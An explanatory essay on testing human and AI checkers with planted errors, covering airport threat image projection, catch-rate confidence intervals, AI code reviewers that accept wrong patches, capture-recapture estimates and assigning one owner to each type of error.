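The safest method is to plant errors in a copy of the work. After the check, somebody transfers the checker's corrections of real errors to the clean original, and only that version goes out. Software can compare it with the list of planted errors to make sure none rem-ains. Where a missed error could hurt somebody, as with a real patient's medicine, the test should use a simulation.

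The results are most useful when the organiser separates them by type of error. Skepthical, an AI reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, caught 71% of all the errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 47% of those in citations. No other system caught more than 27% of the citation errors. An organisation that looked only at the overall figure might think Skepthical would catch most of its citation errors.

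### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

The most established example is in airport security, where threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it by regulation, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

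Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million threat image projection tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The system inserted a fictional threat into the images of 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was fictional. Staff searched the bag if it wasn't. Otherwise, the screener had to examine the image again with the fictional threat removed, because the bag could also contain a real one.

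Such frequent tests can reveal a fall in vigilance that a count of real threats would never show. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study in which screeners' performance on projected threats fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. But screeners found 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Projected threats are therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking the same screeners over time, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

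Planting errors can also change how people check. Fictional threats make targets less rare, partly to keep screeners alert, and the immediate feedback is meant to motivate them, as the promise of feedback did in the Berlin experiment. Detection improved at this airport over the four years, but the study had no comparison group without projection, so practice, training or the selection of better screeners could explain the improvement.

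### When people learn to spot the planted errors

Buser and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that screeners had come to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of them each year, but a screener might still see the same gun several times. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. At that level the test also no longer distinguishes good screeners from very good ones.

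Screeners may also notice that an image looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 screeners and 600 images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but they appeared in almost one image in six, so the overall effect was small. Without these odd angles, the miss rate at the airport would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Leaving out sparsely packed bags had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about ten percentage points. A document test has the same weakness if the planted errors always go into short, simple tables.

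An organisation can check whether reviewers have learned to recognise its planted errors by comparing catch rates on new and reused ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the reused errors and 65% of equally hard new ones, much of their apparent skill is recognition. Checkers may also look for planted errors instead of real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fictional threats, projected into images of bags, may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing in it was fictional. Occasional covert tests help guard against this. The organiser also needs to keep tests of AI checkers private, as Litvak expects that publishing a set of planted errors makes it useless for future tests.

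### How uncertain a catch rate is

If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but a reviewer who normally catches 60% or 90% could also get that result. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method.

| Planted errors found | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
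| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Buser and colleagues found that comparing screeners required about 100 projected threats per screener. With that many threats, and if they were hard enough, about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. When a low score has consequences such as compulsory training, they recommend a higher standard, which took an average of 214 threats. A reviewer who meets two planted errors a week would need about two years to reach 214, so a firm would be unwise to discipline anyone for catching only 16 out of 20.

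These intervals assume that each planted error is a separate test, which was not the case in Kwon's study. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and had several AI review procedures check each file three times. A two-pass procedure caught the defect in 22 of 24 reviews, while a single-pass procedure caught it in 14. If the reviews were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only 1.7% of the time, which most researchers would call significant.

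But the reviews were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and procedure, the AI caught the defect either all three times or never, so repeating the review added little information. When the results were counted by file, two passes did better on five files and tied on the other three. If neither procedure was really better, one would still do better on all five of those files 6.25% of the time, so the apparent gain was no longer significant.

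The two-pass procedure caught 20 defects in its first pass and two more in its second. The single-pass procedure caught 14 using the same instructions as that first pass, so most of the gain did not come from the second pass. Eight files are too few to detect a moderate benefit, so Kwon's result doesn't show that a second pass is useless. Kwon estimates that a better test would need between 12 and 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more repetitions would not help.

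The same applies to people. If a reviewer reads a report in a hurry, the hurry affects their chance of catching each of the ten errors planted in it, so those errors are not ten separate tests. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers instead of individual errors.

### How often AI code reviewers accept wrong patches

An organiser can also test checkers with real mistakes, if somebody has established which work is wrong. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

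| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Even the best setting let through 25 of the 55 wrong patches. The reviewers usually rejected only two to four of the 35 correct patches, so a team might hear few complaints about a reviewer that missed half the errors. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of those were wrong.

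These rates depend on what counts as an error. An AI model that examined the stricter tests judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, they checked behaviour the original request did not require, so some of the acceptances may have been reasonable. When Shen and colleagues left those patches out, the benefit of high effort over low was no longer clear for any model.

A checker's catch rate also depends on what counts as a catch. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model had described the defect in its comments. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the wrong patches and described the defect in 16 of those it accepted. Its catch rate is 49% if only rejections count and 78% if descriptions count too. A team whose developers read every comment might use the higher figure, but one whose software merges every approved patch should use the lower one.

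### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two blinded checkers can give some idea of how many errors remain, even if nobody has planted any. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* describes how software engineers use capture-recapture to decide whether an inspection can stop.

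Suppose one checker finds 40 errors and another finds 35, including 28 of the same ones. The second checker found 28 of the first checker's 40 errors, or 70%. If the second also found 70% of all the errors, then 35 is 70% of the total, which must be 50. Together the checkers found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47, so about three remain. The mathematician George Pólya proposed this formula for proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025) explains in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If the checkers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common,

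total number of errors ≈ *a* × *b* / *c*

The formula assumes the checkers miss errors independently. Suppose the document also contains ten errors of a kind that neither checker looks for, such as missing information. Both lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 60 and 13 errors remain undetected instead of 3. The correlation between the checkers' misses would then be about 0.33, less than the average correlation Kohli found between AI models.

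The patches that Shen and colleagues studied can be used to test the method, because the number of wrong ones is known. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, with 22 in common. Together they rejected 34 and missed 21. The formula gives a total of about 36 wrong patches, which would mean they missed only about two. The correlation between the two models' misses was about 0.57, perhaps partly because they come from the same family. Some of the 21 may not be real errors, but the estimate is still too low unless nearly all of them are harmless.

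Human inspectors cause a similar problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no capture-recapture model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* proposes a model that includes the correlation between inspectors, and this model did better in the paper's numerical tests. Planting errors is one way to measure that correlation. If two checkers each miss 20 of 100 planted errors and their misses are independent, they should both miss about four of the same errors. If they both miss nine, the correlation is about 0.3.

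The estimate can also be far too high. If one checker concentrates on figures and the other on wording, each might find 30 errors with only two in common, and the formula would give a total of 450 errors. The formula is therefore suitable only when both checkers have looked for the same errors in the same work.

### Re-checking what the AI passed

When an AI system decides which documents a person reads, the errors it misses are in the documents it passed. A firm can estimate how many errors the AI missed by having people re-check a random sample of those documents. The re-checkers should not know what the AI decided, so the firm should remove the AI's marks and mix the sample with documents the AI flagged.

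Suppose an AI examines 1,000 documents and flags 100, of which 63 contain an error. Reviewers re-check 100 of the 900 it passed and find errors in three. That suggests that about 27 of the 900 contain errors and that the AI caught 63 of 90, or 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the number of missed documents is wide, from about 9 to 76. The reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch 80% of errors planted to test them, the estimate rises to about 34 missed documents, and the AI's catch rate falls to 65%.

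Finding no errors in a small sample is only weak evidence that errors are rare. Kwon had a second AI model re-judge 40 of the verdicts used to score the reviews, and it agreed with all 40. The true rate of disagreement could still have been as high as about 7%. Likewise, a firm that re-checks 40 documents and finds no errors could still have an error rate of about 7%. It would need to re-check about 300 documents and find no errors to lower that limit to 1%.

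Re-checks also need a reliable way to decide who is right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes comparing the errors that clinicians and AI models make on the same cases, which is possible only where experts can establish the correct answer. A hospital would have to repeat the comparison whenever the AI changed, which is hard if the supplier updates it often.

### Comparing each person with and without the AI's result

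A re-check measures the AI but doesn't show whether people read less carefully when they can see its result. To test that, the firm can plant errors in documents, run the AI on them, and record which errors it catches. Software then randomly assigns each document to be reviewed with or without the AI's result. The errors the AI missed are the most informative, because its result doesn't help the reviewer find them.

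Suppose the AI catches 60 of 100 planted errors. The table uses invented numbers for one reviewer.

| Planted errors | Reviewer's catches, AI result hidden | Reviewer's catches, AI result visible |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that the AI caught | 48 (80%) | 60 (100%) |
| 40 that the AI missed | 28 (70%) | 20 (50%) |
| All 100 | 76% | 80% |

The overall catch rate rises when the AI's result is visible, which could hide the fact that the reviewer catches eight fewer of the errors that the AI missed. If the reviewer checked the document first and saw the AI's result only afterwards, the two together would catch 60 + 28 = 88% of the errors. Showing the result at the start may save time, but it means those eight errors are missed.

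Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 93 errors of this kind in each condition. A reviewer who encountered five a month would need about three years. Ten reviewers could reach the total in under four months, but the result would describe the group and could hide the difference between a reviewer who relies heavily on the AI and one who doesn't rely on it at all. In practice, the firm would need more than 93 errors per condition, because errors in the same document or with the same reviewer tend to have similar results.

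## Assigning an owner to each type of error

Suppose a firm's tests show that its reviewers catch 80% of the wrong totals in client reports but only 30% of the claims that the cited sources don't support. The second figure is unlikely to improve unless somebody has the job of improving it. The firm could give each type of error an error owner, one named person who is responsible for catching errors of that type. A colleague or a program can do the searching, but the owner makes sure it happens and explains what went wrong when an error gets through.

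### Drawing up the list

The firm can start by sorting the complaints, corrections and late discoveries of the last year or two according to what a checker would have had to do to find each error. "Wrong number" is a poor type, because a checker finds some wrong numbers by recalculating a table and others by opening the client's spreadsheet. "Total that doesn't match the rows above it" and "figure that differs from the spreadsheet" are better, because a checker can look for each with one method.

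The firm then estimates how often each type occurs, how much harm it does and who could detect it. Complaints are a biased guide to frequency, since a client is more likely to notice a wrong total than a risk the report omits. Planted errors and re-checks of a random sample give better estimates. Detecting an error requires both knowledge and access. A reviewer who has never seen the client's spreadsheet cannot compare the report with it, however careful they are. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) similarly recommends that each reviewer of a software design concentrate on the aspects that suit their experience and expertise.

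Each type of error then gets one owner. With two, each could assume the other had dealt with it. An owner who goes on leave hands the type to a deputy on a known date, so there is still only one owner. Owners also need enough time for the check and the power to hold a report back. Without these, the role only determines in advance who will be blamed, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. One more person owns every error not on the list.

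Somebody also has to settle disagreements. The owner of an error type can decide whether a reported error is real, unless the owner wrote the passage. If the person who reported the error still disagrees, or if two owners disagree about which of them owns it, the decision goes to a senior colleague whom the firm has named beforehand.

Letting a meeting decide which errors to report can lose some that a reviewer has already found. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta compared the faults that individual reviewers found with those that their teams of three reported after a meeting. Professional teams found an extra 5.0% of the known faults at the meeting but lost 6.7% that a member had found beforehand. Reviewers may have forgotten these faults or let their colleagues talk them out of reporting them. A simple safeguard is to let only the owner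 dismiss a reported error, and to require a written reason.

After each miss, the firm reviews its list of error types. If nobody owned that type of error, it needs an owner. If the owner thought somebody else was checking, the description of the type was unclear. If the owner had 20 minutes for a two-hour check, the workload was the problem. Adding a new type after every miss would eventually leave each owner with dozens, so the firm should also merge types that the same check would find.

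### What the AI checks and what it leaves out

An AI can check for a type of error, but a person still has to answer for what it misses. That person, the owner, tests the AI with planted errors before relying on it, repeats the tests when the supplier updates it, and can withdraw it if it does badly. An owner who only receives the AI's reports has little influence over which errors get through.

Reviewers also need to know what they can stop checking. The firm can tell them in a scope statement, which briefly describes what the AI checks, on what material, and what it leaves out. For example, the statement might read: "The AI recalculates row and column totals in tables. It does not compare figures with the client's spreadsheet, read tables saved as images, check sources or look for missing information."

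When the AI flags no errors, the work has passed only within that scope. A single green tick on the whole report hides this limit, so the software should give a separate result for each type of error: errors found, no errors found, or not checked. A file that the AI cannot read should be marked "not checked". In the London breast screening study, the AI could not process some of the women's images, and a programme that treated those women as cleared would have given them fewer checks than before.

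Different kinds of checks can overlap very little in what they catch. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) compared scanning tools, an AI model and a human quality reviewer on five files from AI agent projects. The human read the files first and listed eight problems. The scanning tools, which search code for known patterns, found almost none of them. Semgrep reported nothing in the four files of code. Ruff flagged one of the eight, a line that handled every kind of failure the same way. But it only matched the pattern and did not identify the actual problem, which was that the rest of the program could not tell a failure from a deliberate refusal.

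The AI model looked for what Kwon calls semantic defects, in which valid code doesn't do what its designers intended, such as recording permission for one session as permanent permission. It found many problems that the scanners had not, but in the original test and every repeat, it missed three faults in a document that only the human reviewer reported. The text broke off in the middle of a section, the formatting was inconsistent, and placeholders stopped the sample code from running. The study had only one reviewer, five files and eight problems, so it shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

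Kwon also tested whether detailed instructions improved the AI's reviews. At first they seemed to, but the advantage almost disappeared when a grader scored new reviews without knowing which instructions the AI had received. With the detailed instructions, the AI fully identified a problem in 6 of 24 chances, and with a simpler request it did so in 5. In a later test with 184 runs, about 54 kilobytes of instructions did no better than one sentence. Telling the AI to look for missing sections doesn't mean it will find them, so a firm should base a scope statement on what the AI catches in tests.

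### AI output marked "please verify"

Some people pass on AI output with a general warning instead of a scope statement. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of those whose answers the researchers analysed, 63.6% said the sender should read and verify the work first. Fourteen people (1.4%) objected specifically to unreviewed output with a warning attached. One had received AI-generated material with a request to verify its accuracy and wrote, "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

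Because the question was open-ended, 1.4% is the share who raised the point unprompted, and more might agree if asked. The survey collected opinions at one company and did not test whether such labels lead to more missed errors. They could, because the sender may treat the label as handing over the check, while the recipient sees a polished draft and assumes the sender has at least read it. Copeland and the associate at K&L Gates made similar assumptions about each other when they worked on the *Lacey* brief, although no label was involved.

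A more useful note would be "I recalculated the tables. I have not opened sources 4 to 9. Anna owns the source check and needs the draft by Thursday." The recipient then knows what work remains and who will do it. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend a similar summary for each handoff, listing who is accountable, what the AI contributed, who checked what, which questions are open and what the recipient should do. They also suggest that teams agree beforehand on who checks what and how much checking is enough.

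Running the draft through another AI does not necessarily relieve the sender of responsibility. Some respondents complained about colleagues who did this instead of reviewing their work, since they could have run the same check themselves. If the second model has not been shown to catch unsupported claims, the source owner still has to check for them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Over a year, a firm's draft reports contain 100 errors: 40 arithmetic errors, 30 claims that their sources don't support, 20 omissions and 10 errors of judgement, such as a recommendation that the evidence doesn't justify. An AI catches 95% of the arithmetic errors and nothing else. If the firm relied on the AI alone, 62 errors would remain, 60 of them of types the AI doesn't check.

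At first, the AI and two reviewers all check everything. Each reviewer catches half the errors of every type, and everyone's misses are independent. An arithmetic error gets through only if the AI and both reviewers miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25% of the time. Other errors get through 25% of the time. Together, the AI and the reviewers catch 84.5 of the 100 errors.

The firm then divides the work by type of error. The AI checks arithmetic, and a project manager answers for any errors it misses. One reviewer owns sources and catches 85% of the errors there. The other owns omissions and judgement and catches 80% of those errors. The total number of errors caught rises to 87.5. When the source owner later catches only 40%, the total falls to 74.

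| Type of error | Errors present | Caught when everyone checks everything | Caught with one checker per type | Caught after the source owner slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 40 | 39.5 | 38 | 38 |
| Source | 30 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 12 |
| Omission | 20 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Judgement | 10 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 74 |

Dividing the work catches three more errors than sharing it when everyone does well, but 10.5 fewer when the source owner slips. If the shared check still catches 84.5 errors, dividing the work is better on average only when the chance of such a slip is below about 22%. A smaller slip, from an 85% catch rate to 75%, is enough to erase the advantage.

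When two reviewers both check sources, one reviewer's carelessness does less damage because the other is still checking. If one of the two original reviewers became careless about sources to the same degree, that reviewer's catch rate for source errors would fall from 50% to about 24%. The pair would miss about four more source errors, compared with 13.5 more when a careless source owner works alone.

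The firm therefore needs to measure an exclusive owner's catch rate. Suppose it plants 20 source errors and investigates if the owner finds 12 or fewer. If the owner's catch rate had fallen to 40%, this rule would detect the fall about 98% of the time. If the rate were still 85%, the rule would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. But it would detect a fall to 75% only about 10% of the time, even though that fall cancels the benefit of dividing the work.

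The firm could also have the other reviewer re-check the sources in a random fifth of the reports. If that reviewer catches 80% of what the owner missed, the re-check would find fewer than one error a year before the slip to 40% and about three a year after it. That adds little to the total, but the firm could tell from a run of findings that something had changed. Knowing that a miss may be found could also help the owner stay careful, as the promise of feedback did in Berlin.

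### How much of the gain comes from ownership

The catch rates of 85% and 80% are assumptions, but extra time alone could explain them. Suppose each reviewer used to split their time equally between arithmetic, sources and everything else. An owner who checks only one of these has three times as long for it. If a reviewer finds the same fraction of the remaining errors every minute, tripling the time raises a catch rate of 50% to 87.5%.

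On that model, the firm could do equally well without dividing the rest of the work. If both reviewers stopped checking arithmetic and both checked everything else, each would have one and a half times as long and would catch about 65%. Together they would catch 87.5%, the same as an owner working alone, so the gain would come from leaving the arithmetic to the AI.

Giving each type of error to one checker works better than sharing the search if sharing makes people careless, or if two people who read the same material tend to miss the same errors. Earlier experiments give some support for both effects. Having one checker per type also works better if people become more skilled at finding a type of error by concentrating on it. The firm can also trace each miss to one person's search, so it learns whose time, training or instructions need to change.

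Several people can check for a type of error that has one owner. A hospital could make a senior pharmacist the owner of wrong doses and still have two people calculate every high-risk dose independently. The pharmacist would then be accountable for whether the calculations were independent. For errors that could seriously harm somebody, this makes more sense than having only one person check, because if one person misses an error, the other can still catch it.

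### Responsibility matrices and directly responsible individuals

Many organisations already write down who does what in a responsibility matrix. In the common RACI version, each row is a task and each column a person. The letters in each cell show who is responsible for doing the task, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. Usually only one person is accountable for each task.

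A matrix with a single row for "review the report" would not have prevented the wrong total, because both reviewers would have been responsible for the review and each could still have left the figures to the other. Giving each type of error its own row makes it easier to see when nobody is checking for one. In the worked example, the AI checks the arithmetic, and the project manager is accountable for that check.

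Some companies name a directly responsible individual for each project or decision, a practice often associated with Apple. This makes it clear whom to ask, but the person responsible for a whole report may still not know that nobody has opened the sources. Meta tested a similar idea by naming reviewers for individual code changes, but did not count missed faults.

Neither tool ensures that anyone looks carefully. The pharmacist at UCSF knew that checking the order was his job and still missed the overdose. Naming an owner helps most when people are unsure whose job something is, as the lawyers in *Lacey* were.

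### Code-owner files

On GitHub, a project can list the owners of particular files or folders in a file called CODEOWNERS. When a pull request changes one of those files, GitHub asks the owners to review it. The project can also require an owner's approval before anyone merges the change.

Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, examined more than 844,000 pull requests in 222 projects that assign owners to files. Owners reviewed, approved or merged 19% of them. Many of these pull requests changed no file with an owner, so the figure understates how often owners acted on changes to their own files. In a smaller sample of changes to owned files, one from each of 162 projects, an owner took part in about 40%, so most still went ahead without a recorded action by an owner.

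After 139 projects adopted a file listing individual code owners, the number of review actions per pull request stayed about the same, but the listed owners' share of them rose from 20% to 25%. The share done by people who had written at least 5% of a file's code but were not listed as owners fell from 45% to 32%. Other developers did the rest. Lulla and colleagues measured review activity but not defects, so the shift could have brought in more careful reviewers or moved the work away from people who knew the code better.

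The list can also go out of date. The researchers examined ten owners who were not among their projects' 100 most frequent contributors. Three of them made no changes and neither opened nor reviewed a pull request between 2022 and 2024. Listing an owner who has moved on is worse than listing no one if colleagues still assume that person is checking.

Code-owner files also divide responsibility by location in the code rather than by type of error. The owner of a payment folder is responsible for its security, speed and correctness, but may be good at judging only one of these. A flaw caused by two folders handling dates differently may be neither owner's responsibility. A project could keep its file owners and add an owner for security errors across all folders, who would decide which changes need a specialist's review.

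### Checklists split by role

Checklists split by role come closest to assigning each reviewer a type of error to find, and researchers have tested them by counting the faults that teams find. Parnas and Weiss wanted each reviewer to read for a specific purpose and answer a questionnaire written for that purpose. A reviewer who has to answer questions about the design can't simply sign that they have read it.

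Porter and Votta tested a similar approach with 48 graduate students and 18 professional software developers. Teams of three looked for faults in two descriptions of what software should do, one for a car's cruise control and the other for a system that monitors water levels. The researchers already knew of 26 faults in the first document and 42 in the second, none of them planted. Each reviewer had two hours to read.

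In some teams, all three reviewers had the same general list of fault types and used their own methods. In others, they all used the same detailed checklist. In the remaining teams, each reviewer followed a procedure for a different class of fault: inconsistent data, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. The table shows the average share of known faults each kind of team found, calculated from the published team results.

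| | Own methods | Same checklist for everyone | One class of fault each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals | 26% | 16% | 38% |

In both groups, the teams that found the most faults were those whose reviewers each looked for a separate class of error. All teams had the same time limit, so longer reading doesn't explain the difference. Teams that shared a checklist did no better than teams whose reviewers used their own methods, and among the professionals they did worse. Giving every reviewer the same longer list is therefore not a substitute for dividing the list among them.

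The professionals completed only four inspections with each method, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Reviewers assigned their own class of fault also received a step-by-step procedure for finding it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the assignment from that of the procedure. Dividing the faults without a procedure, as a responsibility matrix does, might achieve less.

Results from other groups are mixed. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the comparison in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and found no advantage for the separate procedures. A related method, perspective-based reading, divides reviewers by point of view. As *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) defines it, one inspector might read as a designer, another as a tester and a third as a user. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation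 of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several experiments in which this method found more errors than a checklist, including one with professional developers. The list is a short survey of related work, so it may omit comparisons that found no difference.

The experiments give moderate support for dividing a search among reviewers who each have a suitable method. They used short technical documents and reviewers who had just been trained, so it is uncertain whether the benefit lasts through a year of routine reports. This is another reason to measure each owner's catch rate.

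### Types that overlap

If the author miscopies a figure from a source into a table, the mistake could count as an arithmetic error or a source error. If each owner thinks the other is responsible for it, neither may check for it. Defining each type of error by the check that finds it settles many such cases. Here, comparing the table with the source would reveal the mistake, but recalculating the table would not if the author used the wrong figure consistently, so the mistake belongs to the source owner.

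The firm can test its definitions by giving the owners 20 past errors and asking each owner separately which ones are theirs. Errors that nobody claims are the most urgent, because nobody would have looked for them. If two owners claim the same error, they may duplicate work, but at least one is likely to look for it. The firm should still decide who answers for that error, since each owner may stop looking once they learn that the other is checking.

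Some errors appear only when a reader compares two parts of the work. A report might assume 3% inflation in one chapter and 5% in another, with correct arithmetic and a sound source in each. Inconsistency between chapters therefore needs to be its own type of error, with an owner who reads the whole report.

### Owners who stop looking elsewhere

Porter reports that in his experiments, reviewers assigned one type of error found more errors of that type and no fewer of the others. But they had worked this way for only a few hours. Someone who has checked only sources for a year might overlook an obvious gap in the argument because checking the argument is a colleague's job.

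It helps if each owner searches for one type of error but everyone reports any error they notice. The firm can test this by occasionally planting a wrong total in a passage that the person who checks sources has to read. It should not count a miss against that person, whose job was to search for a different type of error. If almost nobody reports the planted errors, the firm will know that catching each type depends almost entirely on its own check.

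### Errors that are not on the list

A list of past failures can't include a kind of error that no one has ever noticed. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) makes this objection to checklists. Inspectors whose questions come from earlier defects may not look for anything else, and so may miss whole classes of defects. Porter and Votta estimated after their experiment that the procedures they gave reviewers addressed fewer than half of the known faults.

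The owner of errors that aren't on the list needs a method and protected time. One method is to read the finished report as the client would, without the list, and try to act on it. Someone who tries to plan next year's budget from the report may notice that it gives no date for a price increase, even if nobody had thought of missing dates as a type of error. The owner should do this before seeing the other checkers' results, so that their marks don't suggest where to look.

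This owner can't reasonably answer for every unexpected error, but the firm can expect them to do the reading, follow up anything odd that colleagues report, and investigate when an unlisted error gets through. The firm can also test them by having somebody else plant errors that fit none of the listed types. The owner keeps responsibility for each new type of error until somebody else agrees to take it.
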